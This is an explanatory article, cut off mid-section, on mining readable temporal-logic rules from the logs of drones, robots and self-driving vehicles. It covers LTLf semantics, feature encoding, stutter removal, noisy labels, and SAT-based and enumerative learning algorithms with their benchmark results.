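# Readable temporal-logic rules learned from the logs of drones and self-driving vehicles

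## What a temporal-logic rule says about a recorded run

Specification mining automatically infers formal statements about a system from records of its behaviour. For a drone, a robot or a self-driving car, the records are logs of its flights or drives. The statements are often short formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. In *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*, Roy (2024) gives two reasons for wanting them. They can explain a complicated system to people, and they can serve as input to formal verification, which mathematically checks a system against a precise statement of what it should do.

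A simulated drone supplies two examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, ran a learning algorithm on recorded flights and published these formulas among the results:

- G(yaw change → roll change)
- (F glide) → (G glide)

Their English reading of the first formula is "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, which changes the heading, and roll is a tilt to one side, so the formula fits an aircraft that banks into its turns. They read the second as "either the UAV always glides, or it never glides", where a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle and gliding is flying without thrust. The second is odder because it rules out a flight that climbs under power and then glides home. The English is also less precise than the formulas. "Accompanied" could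 mean at the same instant or a moment later, but the formula allows only one of these.

### Runs, features and traces

A run is one recorded operation of a vehicle, such as a flight or a drive. A feature, or atomic proposition, is a statement about the vehicle that is true or false at each time step, such as "low battery". The trace of a run is the finite sequence of its feature values over time. With the four features low battery, glide, yaw change and roll change, each step has one of 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of values. The trace omits everything else, including the altitude and the size of the yaw change.

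A rule is a temporal-logic formula that an algorithm has inferred from traces. It is either true or false of any given trace. The result applies only to that trace, so a claim about the vehicle requires further argument.

### The operators, and what happens at the last step

The rules above belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about a sequence of steps. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logics to computer science in the late 1970s to reason about programs that keep responding to inputs (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015, *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*). Such a program may never stop, so the original LTL describes infinite sequences. Recorded runs end, so work on them mostly uses LTLf, which interprets the same language over finite traces. All the LTL rules below use this interpretation.

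A formula is either a feature p or a combination of smaller formulas φ and ψ:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬ and ∨ mean "not" and "or". The remaining operators are shorthand: φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") stands for (¬φ) ∨ ψ, F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F¬φ. For a trace with steps 1 to n, the following clauses fix whether a formula is true at step i:

- A feature p is true at step i if the trace lists it as true there.
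- ¬φ, φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ work as in ordinary logic, within the one step. In particular, φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.
- X φ ("next") is true at step i if a step i + 1 exists and φ is true at it.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to n.
- G φ ("always") is true at step i if φ is true at every step from i to n.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

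A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. F, G and U all include the current step, and U requires ψ to occur before the trace ends.

At the last step of a trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. Both "X low battery" and "X ¬low battery" are therefore false there. The formula ¬X¬φ expresses "if there is a next step, φ holds at it". In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi use ¬X true to mark the end of the trace, since it is true only at the last step.

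A delivery robot from Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, shows X and U at work. The intended behaviour is that a delivery follows every pickup, with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

A two-step trace with a pickup and then a delivery satisfies the formula, because the delivery at step 2 immediately fulfills the "until". A one-step trace in which pickup and deliver are both true fails, because X requires a next step and there is none. The trace pickup, pickup, deliver also fails, because the second pickup comes before the delivery. The similar formula G(pickup → F X deliver) accepts that last trace, even though both formulas could be casually described as "every pickup is followed by a delivery".

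Some formulas lose much of their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite sequence, GF p means that p keeps recurring forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that p is true at the last step. F p holds at the last step only if p does, and if p holds there, F p also holds at every earlier step. FG p reduces to the same condition. More generally, "always" means until the recording stops, and "eventually" means before it stops. If a log ends one step before the robot delivers the parcel, it violates the robot's rule.

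### Two rules on a six-step flight

The table shows an invented flight of six steps in which the drone glides throughout, turns twice and runs low on battery halfway through. The last column gives the part of the yaw rule inside the G operator.

| Step | Low battery | Glide | Yaw change | Roll change | Yaw change → roll change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false | true |
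| 2 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | false | true |
| 5 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 6 | true | true | false | false | true |

The last column shows whether the implication in G(yaw change → roll change) is true at each step. At steps 1, 4 and 6 there is no yaw change, so the implication is true by default. At step 3 the drone rolls without yawing, which the rule permits because it requires a roll change only when the yaw changes. At steps 2 and 5 yaw and roll both change. All six entries are true, so the G formula is true at step 1 and the trace satisfies the rule.

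Only steps 2 and 5 test the rule, though. If the drone had flown straight the whole way, the rule would have been true of the flight without any turns to support it, which logicians call vacuous truth.

The trace also satisfies (F glide) → (G glide), because both sides are true at step 1. F glide is true because the drone is gliding at that step, and G glide is true because it glides at all six steps. A flight under power from start to finish would also satisfy the rule, since the left side would be false. A flight that mixes gliding and powered flight breaks the rule, because it makes the left side true and the right side false.

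If we changed only the roll change entry at step 5 to false, the implication would be false at that step, because the yaw changes and the roll does not. G(yaw change → roll change) would then be false at every step from 1 to 5. It would still be true at step 6, because G covers only the current and later steps. The verdict on the trace is the value at step 1, so the yaw rule would fail. The glide rule, which does not mention roll, would still hold.

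G requires the condition to hold at every step, so one bad step makes the whole trace fail. In a flight of ten thousand steps, a single sensor glitch would have the same effect as a drone that never banks at all. The roll must also change at the same step as the yaw. If the roll came at step 6, one step after the yaw, the trace would still fail, even though a pilot might well say that the roll accompanied the turn. The rule G(yaw change → (roll change ∨ X roll change)) allows a lag of one step, and this version of the flight satisfies it.

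### The size of a rule

Learning algorithms prefer short formulas, so they need a measure of length. The size of a rule is the number of its distinct subformulas, meaning the formula itself and every smaller formula inside it, with repeats counted once. The yaw rule has size four:

1. yaw change
2. roll change
3. yaw change → roll change
4. G(yaw change → roll change)

The glide rule also has size four: glide, F glide, G glide, and the whole implication. The feature glide appears twice in the formula but counts once. The lag-tolerant yaw rule has size six.

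Not everyone counts distinct subformulas, which makes sizes awkward to compare between papers. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, count the nodes of the formula's syntax tree, including repeats, which gives the glide rule size five. Roy and Huang also count tree nodes but treat a negated feature as a single node, so G(p → F ¬q) has size five by their count and six by distinct subformulas. These differences are only a node or two for small rules, but they can be much greater for large ones. Neider and Roy (2025) note in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that the tree can have exponentially more nodes than there are distinct subformulas.

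Size is also a poor guide to how much a rule forbids. Four features give 16 combinations at each step, so there are 16⁶ = 16,777,216 possible six-step traces. The yaw rule excludes 4 of the 16 combinations at each step, which leaves 12⁶ = 2,985,984 traces, about 18 per cent. The glide rule is the same size but leaves only 2 × 8⁶ = 524,288 traces, about 3 per cent.

### From program bugs to vehicle logs

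The term "specification mining" comes from ordinary software. By 2002, verification tools could search all possible executions of a program for errors, but only if somebody first described correct behaviour formally, which programmers were reluctant to do. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus therefore recorded a program's calls to a software library and inferred the correct protocol from the recordings.

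One example from Ammons and colleagues is a network server that should create a socket (a communication endpoint), prepare it, accept connections one after another, and finally close it. The program has a bug that leaves the socket open on one exit. If the program rarely takes that exit, nearly all its traces still show the correct protocol. The tool learns a state machine with weights for how often each transition occurs and deletes the rare transitions, and a person inspects what remains. A verification tool can then check every path through the program against the result and find the unclosed socket. The method assumes, as Ammons and colleagues acknowledge, that common behaviour is often correct. This assumption is reasonable for a program that has passed its tests, but less so for a driving system when the main evidence that it works is that it has not crashed yet.

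They mined finite automata rather than formulas. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and, for each state and each possible step, exactly one next state; it accepts a trace if it ends in a designated final state. The yaw rule corresponds to a two-state automaton (intact, broken) and the glide rule to one with four states (nothing read yet, gliding so far, powered so far, mixed). At this size, a diagram is about as easy to follow as the formula. With delays, the automaton can be much larger than the formula. "Whenever p holds, q holds ten steps later" is a formula of size 14, but its automaton has to track which of the last ten steps had p, and that takes on the order of 2¹⁰ states, as Roy's thesis explains for the general case. Automata are more expressive, however. One can accept exactly the traces of even length, which De Giacomo and Vardi show no LTLf formula can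 do. They suspect that people avoid automata as specifications because automata seem "too procedural". Small formulas often turn into English almost word for word, as Roy notes, but that does not prove that people understand them. Roy also grants that interpretability is highly subjective and has no established measure.

A neural network that classifies runs as good or bad is even less like a temporal-logic rule. It can work on raw signals, without anyone choosing features beforehand, but it outputs only a label or a score, and the reasons for that output are spread across the network's weights. By contrast, the altered flight breaks the yaw rule because of what happens at step 5, which anyone can confirm from the table. Neural networks can also help search for formulas. Two of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of mining methods use them this way, and only those two offer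 no guarantee about the result. They still output a formula, though, so it is easy to check afterwards how well it fits the traces.

Specification mining spread to vehicles partly because written requirements were vague or missing. Jin and colleagues, from Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, had met car-industry requirements such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence", which no program can check as they stand. For systems built on old code, requirements were normally unavailable. The team instead mined temporal-logic requirements from simulations of transmission and engine controllers, using signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numeric thresholds and time limits. The mining revealed a bug in a prototype diesel-engine controller, and a designer confirmed it. Missing specifications, already a nuisance for programmers in 2002, were also blocking verification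 of engine controllers. In November 2026 Roy and Huang still described formalising intended behaviour as complex and error-prone, particularly for non-experts.

The other reason is that outsiders often cannot look inside the controller. Its maker may keep it closed, or it may be a learned policy too complex for even its designers to follow. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) consider a regulator who must certify such a robot and can see only what it does. In one test, the regulator used temporal rules written by people to judge a learned driver in a racing game from 100 recorded runs, without access to the driver's policy. Specification mining also starts from recorded runs, but it has to find the rules as well.

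## How measurements become true-or-false features

A drone's log records angles, rotor speeds, voltages and positions many times a second. Before learning starts, someone has to decide which true-or-false features to compute from these numbers. The mining algorithms that Neider and Roy survey take the list of features as an input and can use only those features in a rule. For example, they can't return a rule about wind unless someone has defined a feature for it.

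In the drone study, Roy and colleagues describe each trace as a summary of "selective binary features" and name four of them. They do not publish the thresholds or the sampling rate, so a reader cannot tell how many degrees count as a change of yaw.

Engineers who write monitors by hand face the same choice. A monitor is a program that reads a run as it unfolds and reports any broken rule. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) bases its specifications for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned aircraft on interviews with the engineers responsible for each component, and checks them against known test runs. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) worked with flight engineers and official standards to write specifications for Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. Their feature for "rotors on" uses two thresholds and a time window. The monitor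 averages the speed of all rotors and compares it with the first threshold. It then averages the resulting yes-or-no values over one second and compares that average with the second threshold, so a momentary dip need not switch the feature off.

### Thresholds and sampling

In an invented flight, a drone records its angles once a second. The table shows how far each angle has moved since the previous reading. "Roll change" means a movement of at least 5°, and the last three columns show whether the rule "yaw change → roll change" holds at three yaw thresholds.

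| Step | Yaw moved | Roll moved | Yaw threshold 2° | Yaw threshold 5° | Yaw threshold 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | true | true | true |
| 2 | 12° | 8° | true | true | true |
| 3 | 3° | 1° | false | true | true |
| 4 | 0° | 0° | true | true | true |
| 5 | 9° | 6° | true | true | true |

At a threshold of 5°, the rule G(yaw change → roll change) is true, and two turns support it. At 2°, the small drift at step 3 counts as a yaw change, and the rule is false. At 15°, the rule is vacuously true because no turn is large enough to count. Raising the yaw threshold can never make a true rule of this form false, since it only removes steps where a roll change is required. Lowering the roll threshold can't either, so anyone can make the rule true by choosing suitable thresholds. Some algorithms learn thresholds from the data instead, but they need a richer logic than LTL.

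The right threshold also depends on the sampling rate. If a drone turns at 20° per second, its yaw changes by 20° between readings taken once per second, but by only 0.4° at 50 readings per second, the rate at which signals reach the German Aerospace Center's monitors. A 5° threshold on the change since the last reading would miss this turn in the faster log.

Steady turns are also a problem for the published yaw rule. In a steady banked turn, an aircraft holds its roll angle while its heading keeps changing. If the steps are short, yaw changes in the middle of the turn while roll does not, and the rule fails. The rule could still hold if each step were long enough to contain a whole turn, or if "roll change" were defined more loosely, for example as any roll away from level. The published description is not detailed enough to tell which of these cases applies.

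Sampling also misses whatever happens between two readings. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, work out when a formula's truth carries over from continuous time to samples. Their main results cover formulas without nested temporal operators, including both drone rules. They adapt the formula in the translation and require every combination of feature values to last for some minimum time relative to the sampling interval. A yaw rate hovering around its threshold can easily violate this condition, because the feature switches rapidly between true and false.

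### Twelve features for the robot R1

Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues (2023) publish their full encoding in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems*. Their humanoid robot R1 takes an object from a person and carries it to a destination, recharging on the way if necessary. Its log records whether it is grasping something, its battery percentage, and its x and y coordinates. Grasping is already true or false, but the other three are numbers, so the team converts each into bits.

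For a number v between v₀ and v₁, they choose a number of bits n and divide the range into 2ⁿ equal intervals, numbered from zero. The reading falls into interval number

⌊2ⁿ × (v − v₀) / (v₁ − v₀)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A reading exactly at the top of the range goes into the last interval. They write the interval's number in binary, and each binary digit becomes a feature, true if the digit is 1. The battery gets three bits and each coordinate four, which with grasping makes twelve features.

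Take a battery level of 68 per cent. Eight times 0.68 is 5.44, so the reading falls into interval 5, which runs from 62.5 to 75 per cent. Five in binary is 101. The first and third battery features are therefore true and the second is false. In the names that Ghiorzi and colleagues use, a "d" marks a digit that does not matter:

| Feature | Battery levels at which it is true |
|---|---|
| B_1dd | 50–100% |
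| B_d1d | 25–50% or 75–100% |
| B_dd1 | 12.5–25%, 37.5–50%, 62.5–75% or 87.5–100% |

The coordinates work the same way with 16 intervals. If x ranges from 0 to 12 metres (an invented range), a reading of 3.3 metres gives 16 × 3.3/12 = 4.4, which falls in interval 4, or 0100 in binary, so only X_d1dd is true. The X in this name stands for the coordinate, not the "next" operator. The feature is true in the second and fourth quarters of the range, so a rule that contains it refers to two separate strips of floor.

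Of the three battery features, an engineer would probably choose only the first. "At least 25 per cent" requires B_1dd ∨ B_d1d, and "at least 37.5 per cent" requires B_1dd ∨ (B_d1d ∧ B_dd1), which has size five. No combination of the three features can express "at least 20 per cent". An algorithm that looks for short formulas will therefore favour a cutoff at 50 per cent over one at 37.5 because of the binary encoding. It also treats B_dd1 as equal in simplicity to B_1dd, although B_dd1 describes four disconnected bands. A fall from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent flips all three features, but a much larger fall, from 99 to 88, flips none.

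One feature per cutoff would be easier to read, but it would take 38 features, with seven for the battery, fifteen for each of the two coordinates, and one for grasping. Ghiorzi and colleagues designed their search for logs with up to about a dozen features, and every extra feature multiplies the number of formulas to try.

### Removing repeated states

Ghiorzi and colleagues add a step to the trace for every log message. Many messages leave all twelve features unchanged, so the traces become long and repetitive. The researchers stopped one search on such traces after 16 hours without a solution. To fix this, they collapsed each run of identical consecutive steps into one, which shrank the data by a factor of up to 86.

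They argue that dropping the repeats loses little. They assume nothing about how often or how regularly messages arrive, so the number of repeats doesn't reliably indicate elapsed time. Two identical executions could produce different numbers of repeats just because one was logged more often.

The removal changes what X means, though. "At the next step" now means "after the next change in any of the twelve features", which might come a fraction of a second or ten minutes later. The trace also no longer shows how long a state lasted. A robot that waits two seconds at a closed door leaves the same trace as one that waits five minutes, unless the battery level crosses a boundary in the meantime. The meaning of X also depends on features that the rule does not mention. With a finer grid for the coordinates, for example, a moving robot reaches its "next step" sooner.

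Kučera and Strejček (2005), in *The stuttering principle revisited*, explain that a formula without X has the same truth value whether a state appears once or several times in a row. If a formula has X nested n deep, its truth value is the same for n + 1 consecutive copies of a state as for any larger number. Neither drone rule uses X, so removing consecutive repeats never changes its verdict.

The lag-tolerant yaw rule, G(yaw change → (roll change ∨ X roll change)), is not safe. Suppose a drone yaws for two steps and rolls only at the third. The rule fails at step 1 because there is no roll at step 1 or step 2. Removal merges the first two steps, so the roll comes directly after the yaw and the rule becomes true.

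The same thing happens to the delivery robot's rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The trace pickup, pickup, deliver violates the rule, but removing the repeated pickup leaves pickup, deliver, which satisfies it. The removal corrects a false alarm if the robot picked up one parcel and logged it twice, but hides a real violation if it picked up two parcels. The trace alone does not show which happened.

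Repeats do not affect some formulas that contain X. In *Practical Stutter-Invariance Checks for ω-Regular Languages*, Michaud and Duret-Lutz give the example F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b)), which describes a moment when a stops and b holds. Removing repeats preserves this change of state. Their software automatically tests whether a formula over infinite sequences has this property, called stutter-invariance. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* and considered it vital for a specification language. Merz (2026) notes in *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* that Peled and Wilke showed that any stutter-invariant LTL formula can be rewritten without X. A learner could therefore drop X for logs like R1's, although the known translations can make a formula much longer. Ghiorzi and colleagues kept X, and one of their learned rules uses it in a way that repeats can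 affect, so anyone checking that rule on a new log has to remove the repeats first.

### Different runs, same trace

Suppose R1 passes a pillar whose edge is at x = 3.00 metres. At the closest point in one run, its side is at 3.02 metres, 2 centimetres from the pillar. In another run, it is at 3.60 metres, 60 centimetres away. On the invented 12-metre range, both positions fall into interval 4, which runs from 3.00 to 3.75 metres. If the other features also match, the near miss and the wider pass have the same trace, so every formula has the same truth value for both.

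If an engineer labels the first run a failure and the second a success, no rule can be true of all successes and false of all failures. Conversely, Ghiorzi and colleagues prove that if no trace appears in both groups, some formula separates them, though it may be too long to be useful. So when no formula separates the groups, the problem is in the features or the labels, and a better search will not help. A fifth bit for x would separate these two runs, but it would still not distinguish a clearance of 2 centimetres from one of 30.

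A perception error is harder to fix with a finer grid. Consider the rule G(pedestrian ahead → braking) for a self-driving car. If the car's perception system misses a pedestrian, the log records "pedestrian ahead" as false. The implication is then true at every such step, so the run can satisfy the rule even if the car hits the person. The feature actually means "the perception system has detected a pedestrian ahead", and the rule may still be useful for describing how braking relates to detection. Finding the missed pedestrian requires a separate source, such as a person who reviews the video.

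Wrong feature values can also mislead the learning algorithm. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) generated traces from known formulas, altered some values and ran three learners on the result. In one test, they altered x₀ at a single position in traces generated from G ¬x₀ ("x₀ is never true"), and an existing learner called Flie returned G x₀ ("x₀ is always true"). None of the three learners recovered the original formula exactly in any of the ten tests. The alterations may not be the only cause, because the learners could also misclassify between 14 and 25 per cent of the traces, and Fahim and colleagues report no results for unaltered traces.

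Their own method, one of the three, allows for up to k wrong values in each trace. It considers every trace within k changes of the recorded one and requires the formula to fit at least one of them. A six-step flight with four features has 24 values, which gives 25 candidate traces for k = 1 and 301 for k = 2. The method suits isolated glitches better than long runs of errors. If the system misses a pedestrian for two seconds at 50 readings per second, it records 100 wrong values in a row, but the tests used a k of at most 4.

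### Grouping runs before learning

Roy and colleagues also divided their 10,000 drone traces into three groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and then learned rules for each group separately. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. It generally returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the data contain no natural groups.

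A rule learned this way describes the runs in one group. If k-means put all gliding flights in one group, all powered flights in another and the mixed flights in a third, G glide would be true of the first group and G ¬glide of the second, but neither would be true of the whole fleet. These rules would also mostly repeat how the algorithm sorted the flights. To apply either rule to a new flight, an engineer would first have to work out which group the flight belongs to.

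The groups may reflect the vehicle's surroundings rather than its behaviour. In a simulation from *Wind Estimation in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Causal Machine Learning* (2024), a drone flew the same sequence of thrusts in ten wind conditions, five from each of two wind environments. K-means sorted the ten flight paths correctly by environment, with a separation score of 94.55 out of 100. This was the aim of the study, but in specification mining, a rule learned from one of these groups could easily be mistaken for a pattern in the drone's own behaviour when it was an effect of the wind.

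Gaglione, Roy and colleagues later reported in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) that the drone study's three groups of flights "turned out to be not separable" and that the learned formulas described the whole dataset. The rules are therefore more general than the grouping suggests. But the flights came from policies that a computer had learned by trial and error, and the team had grouped them to explain the different strategies, which a formula that is true of all three groups cannot do.

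## Rules that tell successful runs from failed ones

The drone study used flights that were not labeled good or bad. Often, though, engineers know which deliveries arrived and want to find out what distinguishes the failures. The usual approach is to label successful runs positive and failed runs negative, then look for a separating rule, which is true of every positive run and false of every negative run.

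Raha and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should collect waste from an office and then empty it into a container. The robot's trace records the one place it occupies at each step: the hallway (h), the office (o), the container (c) or a wet area (w).

| Run | Label | Places, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | h h h h o h c h |
| 2 | negative | h h h h c h o h h |
| 3 | negative | h h h h h o w c h h h |
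| 4 | negative | h h h h h w o w c w w |

The rule F(o ∧ F X c), "the robot visits the office and later the container", separates run 1 from run 2. Runs 3 and 4 satisfy it too, so Raha and colleagues add a ban on the wet area:

F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w

This rule has size ten and reads like an instruction someone might give the robot. But XXXX o, "the robot is in the office at step 5", separates the same four runs and has size five. The shorter rule works only because the robot happened to reach the office at that step in the one successful run. Nobody would want to require this of the robot, but the four traces don't rule it out.

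### Why a separating rule exists, and why people want a short one

As mentioned earlier, a separating rule exists whenever no trace appears under both labels. The proof shows how to build one. Take a positive trace u and a negative trace v. Since they differ, one of these two cases applies:

- Some feature p has different values in u and v at some step i. If p is true in u, let φ(u, v) be p with i − 1 copies of X in front. If p is false in u, use ¬p instead of p.
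- The traces agree until the shorter one ends, after m steps. The formula "true" with m copies of X in front holds only for the longer trace. Let φ(u, v) be this formula if u is longer, and its negation if v is longer.

Either way, φ(u, v) is true of u and false of v. For each positive trace u, joining the formulas φ(u, v) with "and" across all negative traces v gives a formula that is true of u and false of every negative trace. Joining these formulas with "or" across all positive traces gives a separating rule. The published proof by Ghiorzi and colleagues omits the case where one trace is the beginning of the other, but the theorem still holds.

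The constructed rule is useless in practice. For 50 successes and 50 failures it contains 2,500 comparisons, each with up to hundreds of copies of X. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as on the order of the square of the number of runs times the length of the longest run. The rule encodes differences between particular recordings, so whether a new run satisfies it depends on what the vehicle happens to be doing at a few arbitrary moments. For the waste robot, the construction can produce XXXX o, and a robot that sets off one step later would fail it.

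Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, therefore look for a separating rule that is as small as possible, mainly because people find small formulas easier to understand. Ghiorzi and colleagues also appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that the shortest explanation is the one most likely to be correct and to hold for further runs. This argument has some merit, because there are few short formulas and it is unlikely that any of them would fit hundreds of varied runs by accident. With only four runs, an accidental fit would not be surprising, as XXXX o shows.

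### Searching with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that takes a formula of ordinary logic, without temporal operators, and either finds true-or-false values for the variables that make the formula true or establishes that none exist. Neider and Gavran translate the question "is there a separating rule of size n?" into such a formula. Their original version handles infinite, eventually repeating sequences. Gaglione and colleagues and Neider (2019), a talk also called *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, give the version for finite traces described here.

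The translation represents the unknown rule as a syntax graph. The graph has one node for each distinct subformula, and every node has a higher number than its children. For n = 4, the drone's yaw rule is one possible graph:

| Node | Label | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yaw change | none |
| 2 | roll change | none |
| 3 | → | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G | 3 |

The solver has to fill in such a table itself, using these variables:

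- x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which can be a feature or an operator.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t, u) is true if the subformula at node i is true at step t of trace u.

Constraints then force the variables to describe a real formula that separates the runs:

1. Every node has exactly one label, and node 1 must be a feature. Every other node has exactly one left and one right child, both with lower numbers. The translation ignores children that a label does not need.
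2. The truth values follow from the labels. If node 3 has the label → and the children 1 and 2, then y(3, t, u) must equal y(1, t, u) → y(2, t, u) at every step. If node i has the label X and the child j, then y(i, t, u) must equal y(j, t + 1, u), and it is false at the last step. The other operators have similar constraints.
3. The top node is true at step 1 of every positive trace and false at step 1 of every negative trace.

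The algorithm starts with n = 1 and runs the solver, raising n by one each time until there is a solution. The first solution gives a shortest separating rule, because the solver has already excluded every smaller size. The memorising rule guarantees that the loop ends.

With four features and eight operators, the graph for n = 4 needs 60 variables, and each six-step flight adds 24 truth values. In longer logs, the truth values outnumber the graph's variables. Fifty runs of 200 steps need 10,000 truth values per node.

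The shortest rule need not be unique. Suppose the invented six-step flight from the first section is the only success, and its altered version, which lacks the roll change at step 5, is the only failure. No rule of size three or less separates them, but at least two rules of size four do:

- G(yaw change → roll change)
- F(low battery ∧ roll change)

The battery is low from step 4 onwards, and only the successful flight rolls after that. The second rule therefore means "at some point the drone rolls while its battery is low", which is an absurd criterion for success. Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not rank rules of minimal size, so the solver may return either one. The algorithm can list more separating rules on request, which seems well worth doing. Adding one more successful flight, with a straight final leg on a low battery, would eliminate the absurd rule.

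### Searching by trying everything

Ghiorzi and colleagues simply generate formulas in order of size and test each one on the runs. They count every symbol, repeats included, and allow seven operators: ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U. With R1's twelve features, the number of possible formulas grows like this before any pruning:

| Size | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 624 |
| 5 | 75,648 |
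| 7 | about 12 million |
| 9 | about 2.1 billion |

Storing all the candidate formulas would use up a computer's memory, so the program works on one formula shape at a time. It generates the shape, fills it in with every combination of operators and features, tests the resulting formulas, and discards them before moving on to the next shape.

The program also skips formulas it recognises as duplicates, such as G ¬φ when it has already tried ¬F φ, or ψ ∧ φ after φ ∧ ψ. Deciding in general whether two LTL formulas are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP, so Ghiorzi and colleagues use a hand-picked list of equivalences. The program also alternates between positive and negative runs when it tests a formula. A formula that is true of nearly every run then fails on an early negative one, before the program has checked all the positive ones. Each of these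 changes roughly doubled the speed.

On two sets of synthetic traces, the program was about 100,000 times faster than a SAT-based tool. Ghiorzi and colleagues attribute only about a factor of ten to their optimisations and conclude that even naive enumeration would be much faster than the SAT approach. One reason is that a longer log only slows each test in enumeration, whereas it adds variables to the SAT problem, and the solver's time grows exponentially with them in the worst case. Enumeration therefore suits short, readable rules from long logs, but the program usually ran out of memory on rules beyond a size of 12 to 14.

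Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, describe a stronger way to prune. Their search treats two formulas as duplicates if they have the same truth value at every step of every recorded trace, even if they could differ on other traces. In the two drone flights above, the drone always glides, so glide, F glide and G glide have the same value at every step, and the search keeps only glide. Swapping one for another inside a larger formula cannot change whether that formula holds on the recorded flights, so the search still finds a solution of minimal size.

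### How hard the problem is, and how far the tools have come

Checking whether a given rule of size n separates the runs is easy, so the question of whether such a rule exists is in the class NP. In January 2019 Neider strongly suspected, but did not know, that the question was also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Later proofs confirmed this. Bathie and colleagues cite results that the problem is NP-complete even for restricted fragments of LTLf, in which rules may use only some of the operators, and Raha and colleagues cite NP-hardness for "very small fragments". Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the shortest rule in polynomial time for every set of runs. These results concern the worst case, and a particular robot's log may still be easy.

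Bathie and colleagues get further by giving up the guarantee of a shortest rule. Their tool, Bolt, first enumerates formulas with up to eight nodes in their syntax trees. If none of them separates the runs, Bolt stops looking for new temporal patterns and tries to combine the formulas it already has with "and" and "or". For this it only needs to store which runs each formula accepts, which takes far less memory than storing the formula's truth value at every step.

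In the waste robot example, F(o ∧ F X c) accepts runs 1, 3 and 4, and G ¬w accepts runs 1 and 2. Only run 1 satisfies both, so joining the formulas with "and" separates it from the others. Bathie and colleagues call the task of finding such a combination Boolean Set Cover. A solution exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative run, some available formula accepts the positive one and rejects the negative one. Finding the smallest combination is itself NP-complete, so at each size Bolt keeps only the 100 combinations that classify the most runs correctly. If it reaches size 70 without finding a solution, it splits the runs into smaller groups, solves those separately and joins the answers.

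The benchmark for Bolt has 15,595 tasks, each with a time limit of 60 seconds. The table compares Bolt with Scarlet, Raha and colleagues' tool, and with a 2024 tool by Mojtaba Valizadeh and colleagues that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The GPU tool cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more, so its comparison covers fewer tasks.

| Bolt compared with | Tasks | Solved by Bolt | Solved by the other tool |
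|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 15,595 | 14,374 (92%) | 11,468 (74%) |
| GPU tool | 11,038 | 10,259 (93%) | 10,948 (99%) |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 per cent of the benchmark, and its rule was no longer than Scarlet's in 98 per cent of cases. Bolt's rules for the tasks it solved were on average about 1 per cent longer than the shortest found by any tested tool. The gap in tasks solved was widest on a family of 500 tasks with one positive trace and many negative traces that differ from it in only a few values. Bolt solved 304 of these and Scarlet solved three. Scarlet did better on rules that only list things that must happen at some point, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks to Bolt's 1,082.

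The GPU tool's success is a bit surprising, since Ghiorzi and colleagues had tried a GPU in 2023, found no improvement and suspected that the task was inherently unsuited to one. The later tool stores truth values as strings of bits and processes many of them at once.

All these tasks use artificial traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, most generated from a known formula, but Ghiorzi and colleagues expect robot logs to have hundreds of steps. Longer traces need more memory and give two formulas more chances to differ, so Bolt would prune fewer formulas. Bolt can also return rules far longer than anyone would want to read, so the ability to learn longer rules is more useful to a verification tool than to a person looking for an explanation.

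### When some of the labels are wrong

A single wrong label usually makes a separating rule longer. If someone labels a successful delivery as a failure, the rule has to use some quirk of that run to exclude it from the successes.

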